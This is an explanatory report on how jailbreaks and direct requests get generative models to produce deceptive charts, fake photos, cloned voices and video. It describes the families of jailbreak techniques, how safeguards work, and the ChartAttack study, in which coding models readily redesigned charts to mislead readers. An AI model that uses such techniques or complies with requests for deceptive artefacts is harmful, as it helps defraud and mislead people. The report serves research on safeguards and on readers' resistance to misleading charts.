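# Jailbreaks that make generative models produce deceptive charts, images, video and audio

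## What is a jailbreak, and which deceptive artefacts can one produce?

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a generative AI model to produce something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Jailbreaks spread on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and most of the research that followed dealt with harmful text, such as instructions for making weapons. Generative models now also produce charts, photographs, documents, video and speech, which are often more useful than text for deceiving people. A scammer can use a forged receipt to support a false refund claim, or an imitated voice to ask someone's relative for money. Criminals already use generated text, audio, images and video for scams, fraud, blackmail and defamation, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts published in February 2026 (summarised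 in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*).

People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Presumably almost all of them are harmless. But the images are getting more realistic, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document accompanying a September 2026 release, lists "more convincing deepfakes" (realistic synthetic images of real people, places or events) as a new risk if safeguards were absent.

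### How a prompt becomes text, a picture, a clip or a voice

Developers train a language model on a very large collection of data until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text and images.

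Most image generators use a different method, called diffusion, which Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) describe in their survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*. The generator starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. At each step t, a neural network estimates the noise in the current picture z_t, and the generator takes some of that noise away. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, e_x, that steers every step. The survey writes the network's estimate as ε_θ(z_t, e_x, t). After enough steps, a picture that fits the prompt remains.

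The two kinds of model are no longer fully separate. Some multimodal models also convert pictures into tokens, so a single network predicts both words and images. Commercial products also use a language model to process the prompt before the image generator runs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and reason about a short prompt before it makes the image. The same release also improved the rendering of dense text, which a convincing picture of a document requires.

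A video generator has to produce many frames that are consistent with one another. Liu and colleagues divide the work among three components, one that interprets the prompt, one that handles what each frame shows, and one that controls how the scene changes between frames. Video diffusion models typically refine the whole clip at once instead of one frame at a time, which is slow but often gives photorealistic results. MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* describes a faster method, in which a full-sequence diffusion model trains another model to predict one frame after another.

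A speech generator takes text and a specification of the voice. It predicts the acoustic features of that text spoken in that voice and converts them into a waveform. In voice cloning, the specification is a recording, sometimes short, of a particular person speaking.

### Where refusals come from

A refusal occurs when a model or product declines to produce what the user asked for. It can come from the model's training or from filters around the model.

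Language models mostly learn to refuse after the first, general stage of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer, including polite refusals of harmful requests. In adversarial training, developers create jailbreaks themselves and train the model to handle them properly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls both methods effective but imperfect. Adversarial training needs specific examples of failure, so developers are always patching weaknesses that somebody has already found.

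Filters are part of the product built around a model. ChatGPT, for instance, is a product that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A prompt filter checks the request before anything is generated, and an output filter checks the finished image, video or sound before the user receives it. OpenAI's image product has both. A language model screens the request, and a monitor then examines the input text and images and the output image. OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card describes checks on the prompt, on frames of the finished video and on a transcript of its sound.

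A basic diffusion generator depends heavily on the safeguards around it, because its denoising network returns a picture whatever the prompt and cannot refuse in words. Developers can retrain the generator to stop depicting certain things, a technique known as concept erasure, but the user then gets a different picture rather than a refusal. A harmful request can therefore fail without being refused. OpenAI tested one of the two models behind ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts written to provoke forbidden images. Of these prompts, 77.0% produced a harmless image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden image that would have reached the user. The prompts covered sexual content, violence, politics and other topics, so these figures reflect the product's safeguards as a whole and include no separate rate for deception.

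### Jailbreaks, malicious prompting and direct requests

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards to obtain harmful output. People often use the word more loosely, which causes confusion when the output is a deceptive artefact. Malicious prompting is the broadest term and covers any request for harmful output, whether or not a safeguard has to be overcome. A direct request asks for that output without disguise. If someone openly asks for a forged invoice and the model produces it because neither its training nor its filters cover invoices, that is malicious prompting by direct request, not a jailbreak.

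Liu and colleagues give the idea of a jailbreak a mathematical form. The attacker looks for prompts x that solve

maximise E[S_harm(M_θ(x))], subject to S_tox(x) < ε

where M_θ is the model, S_harm scores how harmful its output is, S_tox scores how harmful the prompt itself looks, and ε is the level at which a filter would step in. In words: get the worst possible output from a prompt that looks innocent. The formula suits gore or pornography, since a plain request for a gory picture tends to contain gory words, and the attacker has to hide them. It suits deception rather badly. A request for a receipt, or for a bar chart with a particular axis, may look innocent from the start, and then it meets the constraint before anyone has disguised anything.

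The most detailed study of deceptive charts, *ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026), is a borderline case of jailbreaking. It borrows jailbreak techniques to have language models design misleading charts, and it calls the result a jailbreaking attack. It also states that it measures whether models follow malicious instructions and does not require proof that a prompt overcame a refusal. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it doesn't show whether a safeguard was bypassed. If a model refuses the direct request but accepts a disguised version, its safeguard has a gap that the developer can try to close. If the model accepts the direct request too, there was no safeguard to test, and a high attack success rate (the share of attempts that a study counts as having produced the forbidden output) doesn't measure how strong the model's defences are.

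The techniques come from work on harmful text and fall into several broad families. Role-play and nested-scenario attacks wrap the request in a fiction or in a task within another task, so that the harmful output appears to belong to the story. In-context attacks place examples of harmful compliance in the prompt and rely on the model's tendency to continue a pattern. Gradual multi-turn attacks, the subject of *SoK* (2026), spread the request over a conversation and approach the forbidden output in steps. Automated search uses software to generate variants of a prompt, test them and keep improving the ones that come closest to succeeding. *ChartAttack* combines the first two families.

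How well these methods work on text keeps changing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, found that many leading models resisted most well-known techniques and that success rates were falling, though it still called them relatively high. It also cites an effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from volunteers and other contributors. These findings don't necessarily apply to pictures or sound, which have different safeguards.

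Some attackers need no jailbreak. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside the developer's monitoring, and its safeguards are comparatively easy to remove. Prompting tricks matter most for hosted products, where users can only type, upload files and view the output.

### Crafted images going in, deceptive images coming out

The phrase "multimodal jailbreak" covers two problems that have little in common. The first is on the input side, where an attacker feeds a model a crafted image or sound to obtain harmful text. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu et al., 2025) reviews this work for audio and video. In its formal definition, the attacker changes a recording x into x\* within a small bound, ‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ε, so that a listener notices little or nothing, yet the model responds with content it should have withheld. The sound is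 used only to manipulate the model, so no person has to believe it.

On the output side, the harmful product is what the model generates, such as a deceptive chart, a fake photograph or an imitated voice. The attacker may have typed only ordinary words. The person deceived is whoever later sees or hears the result, and they may never have used the model.

Asking a model to edit a genuine photograph so that it shows something false is also an output-side attack, even though the input includes an image. The uploaded photograph is ordinary and contains nothing meant to trick the model, and the harm lies in the edited picture. OpenAI's image product checks the uploaded picture and the prompt together, because either may be innocuous alone.

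Results on attacks hidden in a model's input are poor evidence about attacks that make it produce deceptive output, and vice versa. For example, training a model to ignore hidden signals in a recording does not by itself teach it to refuse a request for a fake recording.

The 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues covered both sides, which makes it a useful record of where research stood at the time. It listed sixteen representative datasets for testing models. Seven were for models that take images and text and answer in text, eight were for image generators and one was for video, but none tested generated speech. Liu and colleagues criticised automatic detectors for concentrating on a few concepts, such as violence and pornography, and called for detectors that also cover misinformation. They described harmful outputs that combine several media as "largely unexplored". They warned that a false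 description accompanied by a doctored picture, matching commentary and supporting video could be more credible than any of these alone, but they presented this as a direction for research, not an experimental result.

Work on images, video and speech has grown since then. It includes safety tests such as *SafeGen-Bench* (2026), which covers video made from a picture and a text prompt, and *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), which covers video with sound.

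### Drawn or generated, fabricated or misleading

Deceptive artefacts differ in how a model makes them and in how they deceive. These two differences are independent, as the examples in the table show.

| | Fabricated record | True data, misleading presentation |
|---|---|---|
| **Written as code or a specification, then drawn** | An invoice for a sale that never took place | A line chart with correct values and an upside-down axis |
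| **Generated directly as pixels or sound** | A photograph of an accident that never happened, or a voice message that the supposed speaker never recorded | An infographic with correct figures and symbols drawn out of proportion |

When a language model produces a chart, it usually writes a description of the chart, and ordinary software draws it. In *ChartAttack*, the description is a JSON file, a structured text that lists the data and formatting, which the plotting program Matplotlib turns into a picture. Models produce many documents in the same way, by writing out a web page or a word-processor file. Generated photographs, film and voices have no such intermediate text.

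The intermediate text matters for safety because software can check it without interpreting a picture. A checker could compare the listed values with the original table or detect a reversed axis. Such checks are possible less often as image generators improve. OpenAI advertises better infographic accuracy and layout in ChatGPT Images 2.5, and a chart generated directly as an image has no accompanying file that lists its values.

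Deceptive artefacts differ in how they mislead. A fabricated record is a generated photograph, document, video or recording presented as evidence of something that did not happen. Outside evidence can expose it. For example, a shop may have no record of the supposed sale, or a politician may have been in another city that day. A chart can mislead without containing any false statement if it has a misleader, a design choice that leads readers to a wrong conclusion although the data are correct. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues deliberately left the data unchanged so that a careful reader could still work out the right answer. They point out that changing the values would have turned their test into one of fact-checking, which requires the original table or other external evidence.

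Provenance data (a label, signed record or hidden watermark that shows how a file was made) is more useful against fabricated records, such as fake photographs, than against deceptive charts. Viewers tend to assume that a photograph came from a camera, and a label showing that it didn't corrects that assumption. The same label on a chart gives them very little information, since honest charts are also made with software.

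Some cases are hard to classify. If an imitated voice reads out a letter that the person really wrote, the recording is still a fabrication, because it passes for evidence that the person spoke those words. A chart of invented numbers is also a fabrication, however clean its design. The hardest cases for a model's safeguards are probably designs that are proper in one setting and misleading in another. A vertical axis whose values increase downwards is normal for ocean depth or a team's league position, but on a graph of unemployment it can make a rise look like a fall.

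## How can a chart mislead when every number in it is right?

A chart turns numbers into lengths, positions, angles and areas. Many misleading charts draw these out of proportion to the numbers, which a reader in a hurry may not notice. Darrell Huff's *How to Lie with Statistics* (1954) collected examples, many of them from newspapers. In one demonstration, Huff cut away the lower part of a chart of national income and stretched what was left, so that a small rise climbed halfway up the page. "Nothing has been falsified—except the impression that it gives," Huff wrote, in a passage quoted in *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019).

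In the 1980s the statistician Edward Tufte turned this complaint into the principle of graphical integrity. *A Lie Reveals the Truth* (Ritchie, Wigdor and Chevalier, 2019) describes it as the idea that visual proportions should match the proportions of the data. Tufte also proposed a measure of violations, the lie factor, explained below with a worked example.

Huff and Tufte chose their own examples, but Lo, Gupta and colleagues (2022) searched more systematically for *Misinformed by Visualization*. They queried three search engines and three social media platforms with 50 combinations of words such as "misleading" and "chart", and added every discussion from a Reddit forum about bad charts. They shuffled the resulting 129,125 images and examined them in batches, stopping when 100 flawed charts in a row had shown no new kind of flaw. By then they had looked at 6,500 images and found 74 kinds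 of flaw in 1,143 flawed charts.

Their taxonomy sorts the 74 flaws into 12 categories and five stages of making and reading a chart: choosing the data, choosing the design, plotting, seeing the result and interpreting it. Some flaws only confuse people. A chart without a title, for instance, may leave a reader with no conclusion. Among the flaws that can mislead, truncated axes were the most common, followed by 3D effects, dual axes and marks drawn out of proportion to their labels. Researchers often study inverted axes, but Lo and colleagues found only 19 examples, 11 of which were copies or variants of a single chart about gun deaths in Florida.

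These counts cover only charts that somebody complained about. Lo and colleagues suspect that many subtler cases went unnoticed, so the most common flaws in their collection may simply be the easiest to spot.

### Misleading designs and misleading arguments

A design misleader breaks a rule of charting, for example by starting a bar chart's axis at 48 instead of 0. Reasoning misleaders follow the rules, and *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025), which introduces a collection of misleading charts, describes them as deceptive only in the context of a specific claim. The claim may be in the title, an annotation or the post that accompanies the chart. For example, a correct graph of falling unemployment is misleading if its title credits a new government for a fall that began two years before the election.

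Reasoning misleaders may be the more common kind in everyday arguments. *ChartCheck* (2023), a study of fact-checking for charts, cites Lisnic and colleagues' analysis of Twitter posts, which found that people misled with charts mostly through faulty arguments, such as cherry-picked dates, arbitrary thresholds and unfounded claims about causes. Lo and colleagues' collection looks different, probably because they searched for charts that people had called misleading, and people are more likely to say that about a chart with a strange axis than one with a weak argument.

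In *ChartAttack*, Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues chose eleven misleaders from the taxonomy, requiring each to break a rule of chart design, so their results don't measure how well a model can write a misleading title for a correctly designed chart.

Whether a chart's design misleads a reader depends on the question they are trying to answer. *CALVI* (Ge, Cui and Kay, 2023), a test of how well people handle misleading charts, gives the example of a line chart with an inverted axis. Someone who looks up the value for one year will read it correctly, but someone who judges the trend from the slope will get it backwards.

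### The reading habits that design misleaders exploit

Readers expect a bar twice as tall to stand for a number twice as large. A truncated axis, which starts above zero, breaks that expectation by cutting the same amount from every bar, which makes differences look larger. An axis with too wide a range can do the opposite and hide real changes. *National Review* once tweeted a chart of global temperature with an axis that started at 0 degrees Fahrenheit, which flattened decades of warming into an almost level line.

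Readers also expect higher to mean more. The Florida chart put zero at the top, so gun deaths seemed to plunge after the state's 2005 "Stand Your Ground" law when they had risen. Similarly, readers expect time to run from left to right. Georgia's public health department broke that expectation in 2020, when it charted COVID-19 cases as bars running from the tallest to the shortest, so the dates were out of order and cases seemed to be falling.

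When two lines appear on the same chart, people compare their heights and look for where they cross. With dual axes, each line has its own scale, and the designer can shift or stretch either scale. The crossing point may therefore mean nothing, and two unrelated series can appear to rise together. Designers often have an honest reason for using two axes. If one series runs in the millions and the other in the hundreds, a shared axis makes the smaller one look flat.

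A logarithmic axis spaces values by their ratios rather than by the amounts between them, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000, although the second increase is ten times larger. This suits data that grow exponentially, such as the early spread of an infection. With other data, a reader who overlooks the scale will underestimate the differences between large values.

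Stacking too many layers in a bar chart makes them harder to compare, because only the bottom layer starts from a common baseline and the segments above it start at different heights from bar to bar. *To Cut or Not To Cut?* (Long and Kay, 2024) describes a classic experiment by William Cleveland and Robert McGill in which people judged the ratio of two bars more accurately when the bars shared a baseline.

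3D effects mislead because of how people see depth. The front slice of a tilted pie chart covers more of the page than a slice of equal value at the back. Flat areas also mislead, because perceived size grows more slowly than area. Lo and colleagues cite an exponent of about 0.7, so a circle with twice the area looks only about 1.6 times as large (2^0.7 ≈ 1.6).

Finally, readers assume that charts are drawn to scale. Lo and colleagues use the term "misrepresentation" for charts whose marks don't match their labels, such as a pie chart in which a slice labelled 40% fills half the pie. When Ge and colleagues tested pie charts like this, some participants noticed the conflict and chose to trust either the label or the picture.

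### How a 4% rise comes to look like 100%

Suppose a bar chart compares two values, 50 and 52. If the axis starts at zero, the second bar is 4% taller than the first, which matches the data. If it starts at 48, the chart shows only the part of each bar above 48. The bars are then 2 and 4 units tall, so the second looks twice as large.

Tufte's lie factor is the size of the change in the picture divided by the size of the change in the data:

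lie factor = 100% ÷ 4% = 25

An accurate chart has a lie factor of 1. For two bars with values a and b on an axis that starts at t, the visible change is (b − a)/(a − t) and the true change is (b − a)/a. Dividing the first by the second gives

lie factor = a/(a − t)

The second value, b, cancels out, so the exaggeration depends only on how close the start of the axis is to the first value. For a first bar of 50, an axis starting at 25 doubles the apparent change, one starting at 40 multiplies it by 5, and one starting at 48 multiplies it by 25. Correll and colleagues reproduce a Fox News chart of tax rates in which the second bar is six times as tall as the first. The second rate is only 1.13 times the first, so the lie factor is about 38.

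An attentive reader can still work out the real difference from the axis labels, which show that the chart starts at 48 and the bars reach 50 and 52. The values differ by 2, which is 4% of 50. This arithmetic takes a few seconds, but the reader sees immediately that one bar is twice as tall as the other. If the designer also removes the axis labels, and the bars have no values printed on them, the reader can't calculate the difference.

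Lo and colleagues point out that the lie factor doesn't cover an inverted axis, where every length can be in proportion while the line slopes the wrong way. It also penalizes logarithmic scales and flat maps of the Earth, which distort proportions for good reasons.

### What happens when people read misleading charts

*How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* (Pandey, Rall and colleagues, 2015) reports what Long and Kay describe as the first experiment on deceptive chart techniques. It tested four: a truncated axis, quantities shown as areas, a distorted aspect ratio (a chart's width relative to its height) and an inverted axis. The first three make a difference look larger or smaller than it is, while the fourth reverses the message. Ezera (2016), summarizing the study, reports 330 participants and calls the effects "rather large". According to a course commentary with the same title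 as the study, the line chart with a distorted aspect ratio had the largest effect.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a chart deceived anyone, since people also misread good charts. Ge and colleagues built CALVI to distinguish deception from ordinary misreading. They combined 11 misleaders with 9 types of chart and wrote multiple-choice questions about invented topics, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Each question about a misleading chart has a particular wrong answer that a reader would choose if the misleader worked, and any other wrong answers are unrelated to the misleader. They tried the questions on 497 people, each of whom saw 15 misleading charts mixed with 15 ordinary ones. The final bank has 45 questions and a reliability of 0.81, where 1 means perfectly consistent measurement. The deception rate in *ChartAttack* likewise counts only the wrong answer that the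 attacker intended.

*Various Misleading Visual Features in Misleading Graphs* (Rho, Rau and colleagues, 2024) tested which misleading features do the most harm, using 56 pairs of charts. Both charts in a pair showed the same data and came with the same question, but only one had a misleading feature. The final analysis covered 68 American undergraduates, who were told to work quickly, as if scrolling through social media. The table gives the share of correct answers for ten of the 14 types of feature tested.

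| Misleader | Ordinary chart | Misleading chart |
|---|---:|---:|
| Irregular time intervals, line chart | 95% | 8% |
| Dual axes, line chart | 81% | 16% |
| Inverted vertical axis, line chart | 97% | 17% |
| 3D effect, pie chart | 75% | 21% |
| Logarithmic axis, scatter plot | 98% | 37% |
| 3D effect, bar chart | 90% | 52% |
| Truncated axis, line chart | 88% | 59% |
| Truncated axis, bar chart | 87% | 61% |
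| Axis extended far above the data, bar chart | 90% | 92% |
| Axis extended far above the data, line chart | 90% | 93% |

The worst results mostly came from charts that break a basic expectation about an axis, such as its direction or the even spacing of its values. But the ranking is rough because the type of question varied: students typed in an estimate for truncated and extended axes but chose from a list for inverted ones. An extended axis did no harm when students had to estimate a value, but the chart of global temperature shows that a badly chosen range can hide a trend.

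Rho and colleagues call the effect of truncating an axis negligible, based on odds ratios of about 1.4 for bar charts and 1.5 for line charts. Those ratios are hard to reconcile with their accuracy figures, which imply odds ratios of roughly 4 and 5 and show a drop of more than 25 percentage points, too large to call negligible.

Viewers also find it hard to resist the effect of a truncated axis. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) reports five studies in which 83.5% of participants judged differences to be larger when the axis was truncated. The effect persisted after participants were taught about it, and people who scored well on graph literacy were no less affected. PhD students were susceptible too, although those in quantitative fields were slightly more resistant when they had not been warned.

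A truncated axis can make a change look faster even to people who have read the values. In the last of three small experiments by Correll and colleagues, 25 people stated the values of the first and last bars before rating how quickly the values were changing. Truncation did not make them overestimate the numerical change, but they rated the change as faster when more of the axis was missing. The second experiment, with 32 people, tested bars with a visible break or a faded base to signal the truncation. Neither design significantly reduced the exaggeration, although a sample that small could easily miss a modest benefit.

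Many of the vocational students interviewed for *Debunking misleading graphs effectively* noticed that an axis didn't start at zero but drew no conclusion from it. In *Debunking strategies for misleading bar charts*, Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues compared four ways of correcting bar charts with manipulated axes. All four helped, and an accurate alternative chart helped most, so showing people a better chart may work better than warning them.

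Outside a laboratory, a chart usually comes with a story. In *Misleading graphs in context*, Driessen, Vos and colleagues (2022) showed 247 American adults a line chart of the growing population of a fictional bird in Denmark. Some read that the bird was endangered and others that it was an invasive pest, and some people in each group saw a truncated axis. The story changed their opinion of the trend by 1.86 points on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.25 points for the axis. The population had actually grown by about 16%. People who saw the full axis estimated 17% and 22% on average for the two stories, while those who saw the truncated axis estimated 28% and 29%.

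Driessen and colleagues conclude that the axis had no significant effect on opinions or estimates, because both effects lost statistical significance once they added graph literacy to the analysis. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their larger model lets the effect of the axis vary with literacy, so its main estimate of that effect applies to a person who scored zero on the literacy test. For a person with an average score, the same model still implies an overestimate of about nine percentage points, as the simpler model did. The axis probably did distort people's estimates. The study's stronger finding is that the story influenced people's opinions far more than the axis did, which is a reason to take reasoning misleaders seriously.

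### Is a truncated axis always deceptive?

Experts have argued for decades about whether a chart's axis must start at zero. Huff wanted every chart of positive values to do so. A 2020 blog post from the software company Tableau calls people with this view "Anathemists" and contrasts them with "Line Chart Exceptionists", who apply the rule to bars but not to lines. Alberto Cairo, who wrote *How Charts Lie*, is roughly a Line Chart Exceptionist. A bar represents a value by its length, which a truncated axis distorts, while a line represents values by position and angle. Tufte also advised against wasting space on an empty stretch down to zero in charts of change over time.

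There is a strong case for starting a chart's axis somewhere other than zero when zero has no special meaning or when small changes matter. Zero degrees Fahrenheit is an arbitrary point, and a small movement in a share price can mean a large gain or loss. In such cases, starting the axis at zero can hide what the reader needs to see.

But the experiments don't support a special exemption for lines. In their first experiment, Correll and colleagues showed 40 people bar and line charts with axes that started at 0, 25 or 50%. More truncation made differences seem larger, and this effect didn't differ significantly between bars and lines. They still don't conclude that every axis should start at zero. They think how large a difference ought to look depends on the subject, so designers have to take responsibility for the impression they create.

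Long and Kay found that whether a truncated axis, one that starts above zero, misleads readers depends on their task. They gave 122 people grouped bar charts and assigned each person one of four tasks, comparing or estimating either differences or ratios. Truncation barely affected judgements of absolute differences, because cutting the same amount from two bars leaves the gap between them unchanged. It distorted comparisons of percentage change more. For example, if sales of one product rise from 50 to 55 and sales of another rise from 80 to 90, the second product grew faster, by 12.5% against 10%. If the axis starts at 40, the first product's bar grows by 50% and the second's by only 25%, so the first product appears to have grown faster. An axis that starts between 0 and 20 exaggerates both changes but keeps them in the right order.

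When truncation reversed the order in this way, people were 12.5 percentage points less likely to pick the right answer than with a full axis. They did about as well as with a full axis when truncation preserved the order. Long and Kay therefore accept truncation when the designer knows what readers will use the chart for and the cut doesn't reverse the relevant comparison. If the designer doesn't know how the chart will be used, Long and Kay advise against a fixed truncated axis and suggest that interactive charts may let readers see the data close up without being deceived.

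## Will a language model design a misleading chart on request?

In *ChartAttack*, Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues gave language models a correct chart and a question about it, and asked for changes that would lead readers to a wrong answer. The models usually complied, and people and other models answered less accurately with the resulting charts. But the models that designed the charts were fairly small, open-weight and built for writing code. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of leading assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Studies of similar requests, mostly for misleading scientific work, suggest these assistants would refuse some requests and comply with many others, depending on the model and the wording.

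### From a correct chart to a misleading one

ChartAttack starts with a chart's specification (the JSON file described earlier), a question about the chart and the correct answer. The language model picks one or more misleaders. For each, it writes the changed part of the specification and predicts the wrong answer a reader will give. Ordinary plotting software then draws the altered chart.

Suppose a line chart shows a country's exports rising from 2010 to 2015, and the question asks which year had the highest exports. The model might turn the vertical axis upside down and name 2010 as the intended wrong answer. A reader who answers 2010 has made the mistake the attacker planned, while one who answers 2012 is probably just confused. The intended answer has to be plausible and of the same kind as the correct one, in this case a year.

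Because the data stay the same, any loss of accuracy comes from the design. Even when the data in the file are correct, a 3D effect can hide the tops of the bars so well that nobody can read the right value by eye.

Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues compared eight coding models, with 1.3 billion to 33 billion parameters, to choose the designers. They checked how well each model's choice of misleaders matched those already known to work for a given chart and question. Every model did best when the prompt included five examples from similar charts. Without examples, Qwen models did moderately well and DeepSeek models failed. The final version used Qwen2.5-Coder 14B for vertical bar charts and line charts, and DeepSeek-Coder 33B for horizontal bar charts. Its prompts included examples for the bar charts but not for the line charts.

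### How the authors built AttackViz

The examples came from AttackViz, a dataset the authors built for chart question answering, in which a person or model answers questions by reading a chart. Its main source is PlotQA, an existing collection of charts of real data from sources such as the World Bank. The authors sampled 400 charts of each type (horizontal bar, vertical bar and line) for each of the training, validation and test sets, and kept five questions per chart.

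A program with fixed rules then applied 11 misleaders wherever they suited the chart type. The previous section explained nine of them: truncated, inverted, dual and logarithmic axes, unsuitable axis ranges, disordered items, excessive stacking, 3D effects and marks drawn out of proportion to their labels. The other two are colour schemes that don't suit the data and lines used where they make no sense, such as to join unrelated categories.

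Three multimodal models, QwenVL 2.5, InternVL 3.0 and KimiVL, answered each question twice, first with the original chart and then with the misleading one. The researchers kept a case only if most of the models were right the first time and wrong the second, and their wrong answers agreed. Wrong text answers had to be identical for a majority of the models, and wrong numerical answers had to have a standard deviation below 0.5. This numerical limit is crude because it ignores scale. It requires almost exact agreement when the answers are in the thousands, but allows almost any set of answers between 0 and 1.

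The filter kept 24,900 of 139,095 candidates, or 17.9%. Before filtering, the misleading charts lowered the three models' average accuracy from 63.4% to 53.0%. In the cases the filter kept, they lowered it from 84.3% to 13.2%. Because of this selection, Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues call AttackViz "a curated hard-case benchmark", and its figures are of little use for estimating how often a randomly chosen misleading chart would mislead a model.

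The filter also kept some misleaders more often than others, retaining 39.4% of the 3D charts and 37.4% of the stacked ones but only 5.2% of those with truncated axes. Before filtering, truncation had made no difference to the models' average accuracy, although it reliably makes differences look larger to people. One likely reason is that many PlotQA questions ask which value is larger or largest, and truncation doesn't change the order of the bars.

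Two more collections went through the same process and were used only for testing. ChartQA contains charts from publishers such as Statista and the Pew Research Center, and ChartX covers subjects such as commerce and culture. In a later audit, 97.7% of 17,300 recorded wrong answers passed three basic checks. Another 306 were so close to the correct answer that they would have been scored as right.

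ChartAttack covers only bar and line charts, which account for 64% of the flaws in Lo and colleagues' taxonomy but 49% of the real misleading charts in the collection from *Is this chart lying to me?*. It leaves out other types, such as pie charts and maps, partly because fewer of the 11 misleaders apply to them (two for pie charts and three for maps).

### Wrong answers and intended wrong answers

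Readers of charts often have to estimate, so the study uses relaxed accuracy, which accepts a number within 5% of the true value. If the true value is a and the reader answers r, the answer counts as correct when

|r − a| ≤ 0.05 |a|

For a true value of 200, any answer from 190 to 210 is correct.

The deception rate is the share of answers that fall within the same tolerance of the wrong answer the attacker intended. The paper reports it separately for questions the reader got right on the original chart and questions the reader got wrong. A high rate on the first group shows that the misleader turned right answers into the intended wrong ones, while a high rate on the second would show that it moved the reader from one wrong answer to another.

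A model might answer 100 questions correctly with the original charts. With the misleading charts, it might still get 70 right, give the intended wrong answer to 10 and give another wrong answer to 20. Its accuracy would fall by 30 points, but the deception rate would be only 10%.

### How much the charts misled other models

The authors tested the charts on 19 multimodal models, of which 16 were open-weight and the others were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the in-domain test, the examples given to the designers and the test charts all came from PlotQA. In the cross-domain test, the examples still came from PlotQA, but the test charts came from ChartQA and ChartX.

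Every reader did worse with the misleading charts. On average, accuracy fell by 17.2 percentage points in-domain and 11.9 cross-domain. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues reported larger drops of 19.6 and 14.9 points in the first version of the paper, posted in January 2026, and people may still quote those figures.

The models that read ordinary charts best generally lost the most accuracy. The two largest InternVL-3.5 models and the two Ovis-2.5 models answered 80–86% of questions correctly with the original charts and lost 22–27 points, while the LLaVA-1.6 models started at 28–44% and lost 4–10 points. The three closed models were in between. The stronger models had more correct answers to lose, so their bigger drops don't show that they are easier to fool. Larger models generally lost a smaller share of the answers they had originally got right.

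In-domain, 11.2% of originally correct answers changed to the wrong answer the attacker intended, compared with 1.7% of originally incorrect ones. On PlotQA, only 29.5% of the answers that went from right to wrong matched the attacker's intended answer, and the other 70.5% were different mistakes.

The table shows the average in-domain results for eight of the misleaders. The deception rates are for questions that the reader originally answered correctly.

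| Misleader | Change in accuracy (points) | Deception rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Excessive stacking | −41.5 | 20.0% |
| 3D effect | −30.6 | 10.7% |
| Inverted axis | −19.4 | 15.6% |
| Marks out of proportion to labels | −18.8 | 9.6% |
| Unsuitable logarithmic scale | −18.8 | 6.9% |
| Unsuitable line chart | −9.0 | 6.5% |
| Dual axes | −1.4 | 10.9% |
| Unsuitable colour scheme | +0.4 | 1.2% |

A 3D effect lowered readers' accuracy far more than an inverted axis did, but produced the intended answer less often. On ChartQA and ChartX, 3D effects lowered accuracy by 55.1 and 61.4 points, with deception rates of only 4.2% and 5.0%. It seems that 3D effects mainly make a chart hard to read, whereas an inverted axis gives the reader a clear but false message.

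The effect of a logarithmic scale depended heavily on the question. On questions that required readers to look up a value, it cut accuracy by 60.2 points in PlotQA but only 7.5 points in ChartQA. PlotQA answers are often exact quantities, which the reader has to estimate from the height of a bar or line. ChartQA answers are more often names or months, and the month with the highest value still looks highest on a logarithmic scale.

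The overall deception rates for the cross-domain test, 11.7% on ChartQA and 14.9% on ChartX, need more caution. They are higher than on PlotQA even though accuracy fell less. The authors also report that only 11.3% of the new errors on ChartQA matched the intended answer, which is inconsistent with the 11.7% deception rate. If 11.7% of originally correct answers became the intended wrong answer, and those cases were only 11.3% of new errors, there would be more new errors than originally correct answers. Perhaps some intended answers were within 5% of the correct one, so readers whose answers still counted as correct also counted as deceived. That might also help explain why dual axes had a deception rate of 10.9% while barely affecting accuracy.

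The filtering also makes the accuracy figures harder to generalise. The test questions came from AttackViz, so for each question, at least one misleading chart had already fooled most of the filtering models. ChartAttack did design its own misleading charts for the test, without access to the ones that the rule-based program had made. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues reply that the charts also misled newer models and people. They have a point, though 10 of the 19 readers were newer members of the InternVL and Qwen families, which had also supplied two of the three filtering models.

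### Does the attack need a language model?

The study compared ChartAttack with random choice. For each PlotQA test chart, a simple program picked misleaders at random from those that suited the chart, using as many as ChartAttack had used. ChartAttack lowered the accuracy of one reader, InternVL-3.5 14B, by 25.3 points. The simple program, which did not take the question into account, lowered it by 22.7 points, about 90% as much.

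The language model's small advantage came mostly from truncated axes and unsuitable axis ranges, which require choosing numbers. Many other misleaders involve only a single setting, such as turning on a 3D effect, so both methods often produced identical charts.

ChartAttack also caused 13.2% targeted deception on this reader, which the authors count as part of ChartAttack's added value. The random program had no intended answers, so it has no deception rate to compare. An intended answer is the language model's prediction of how somebody will misread the chart. The reader never sees it, so writing one down doesn't make the chart more misleading. To measure the benefit of targeting, the authors could have had a language model also predict the likely misreading of each randomly altered chart.

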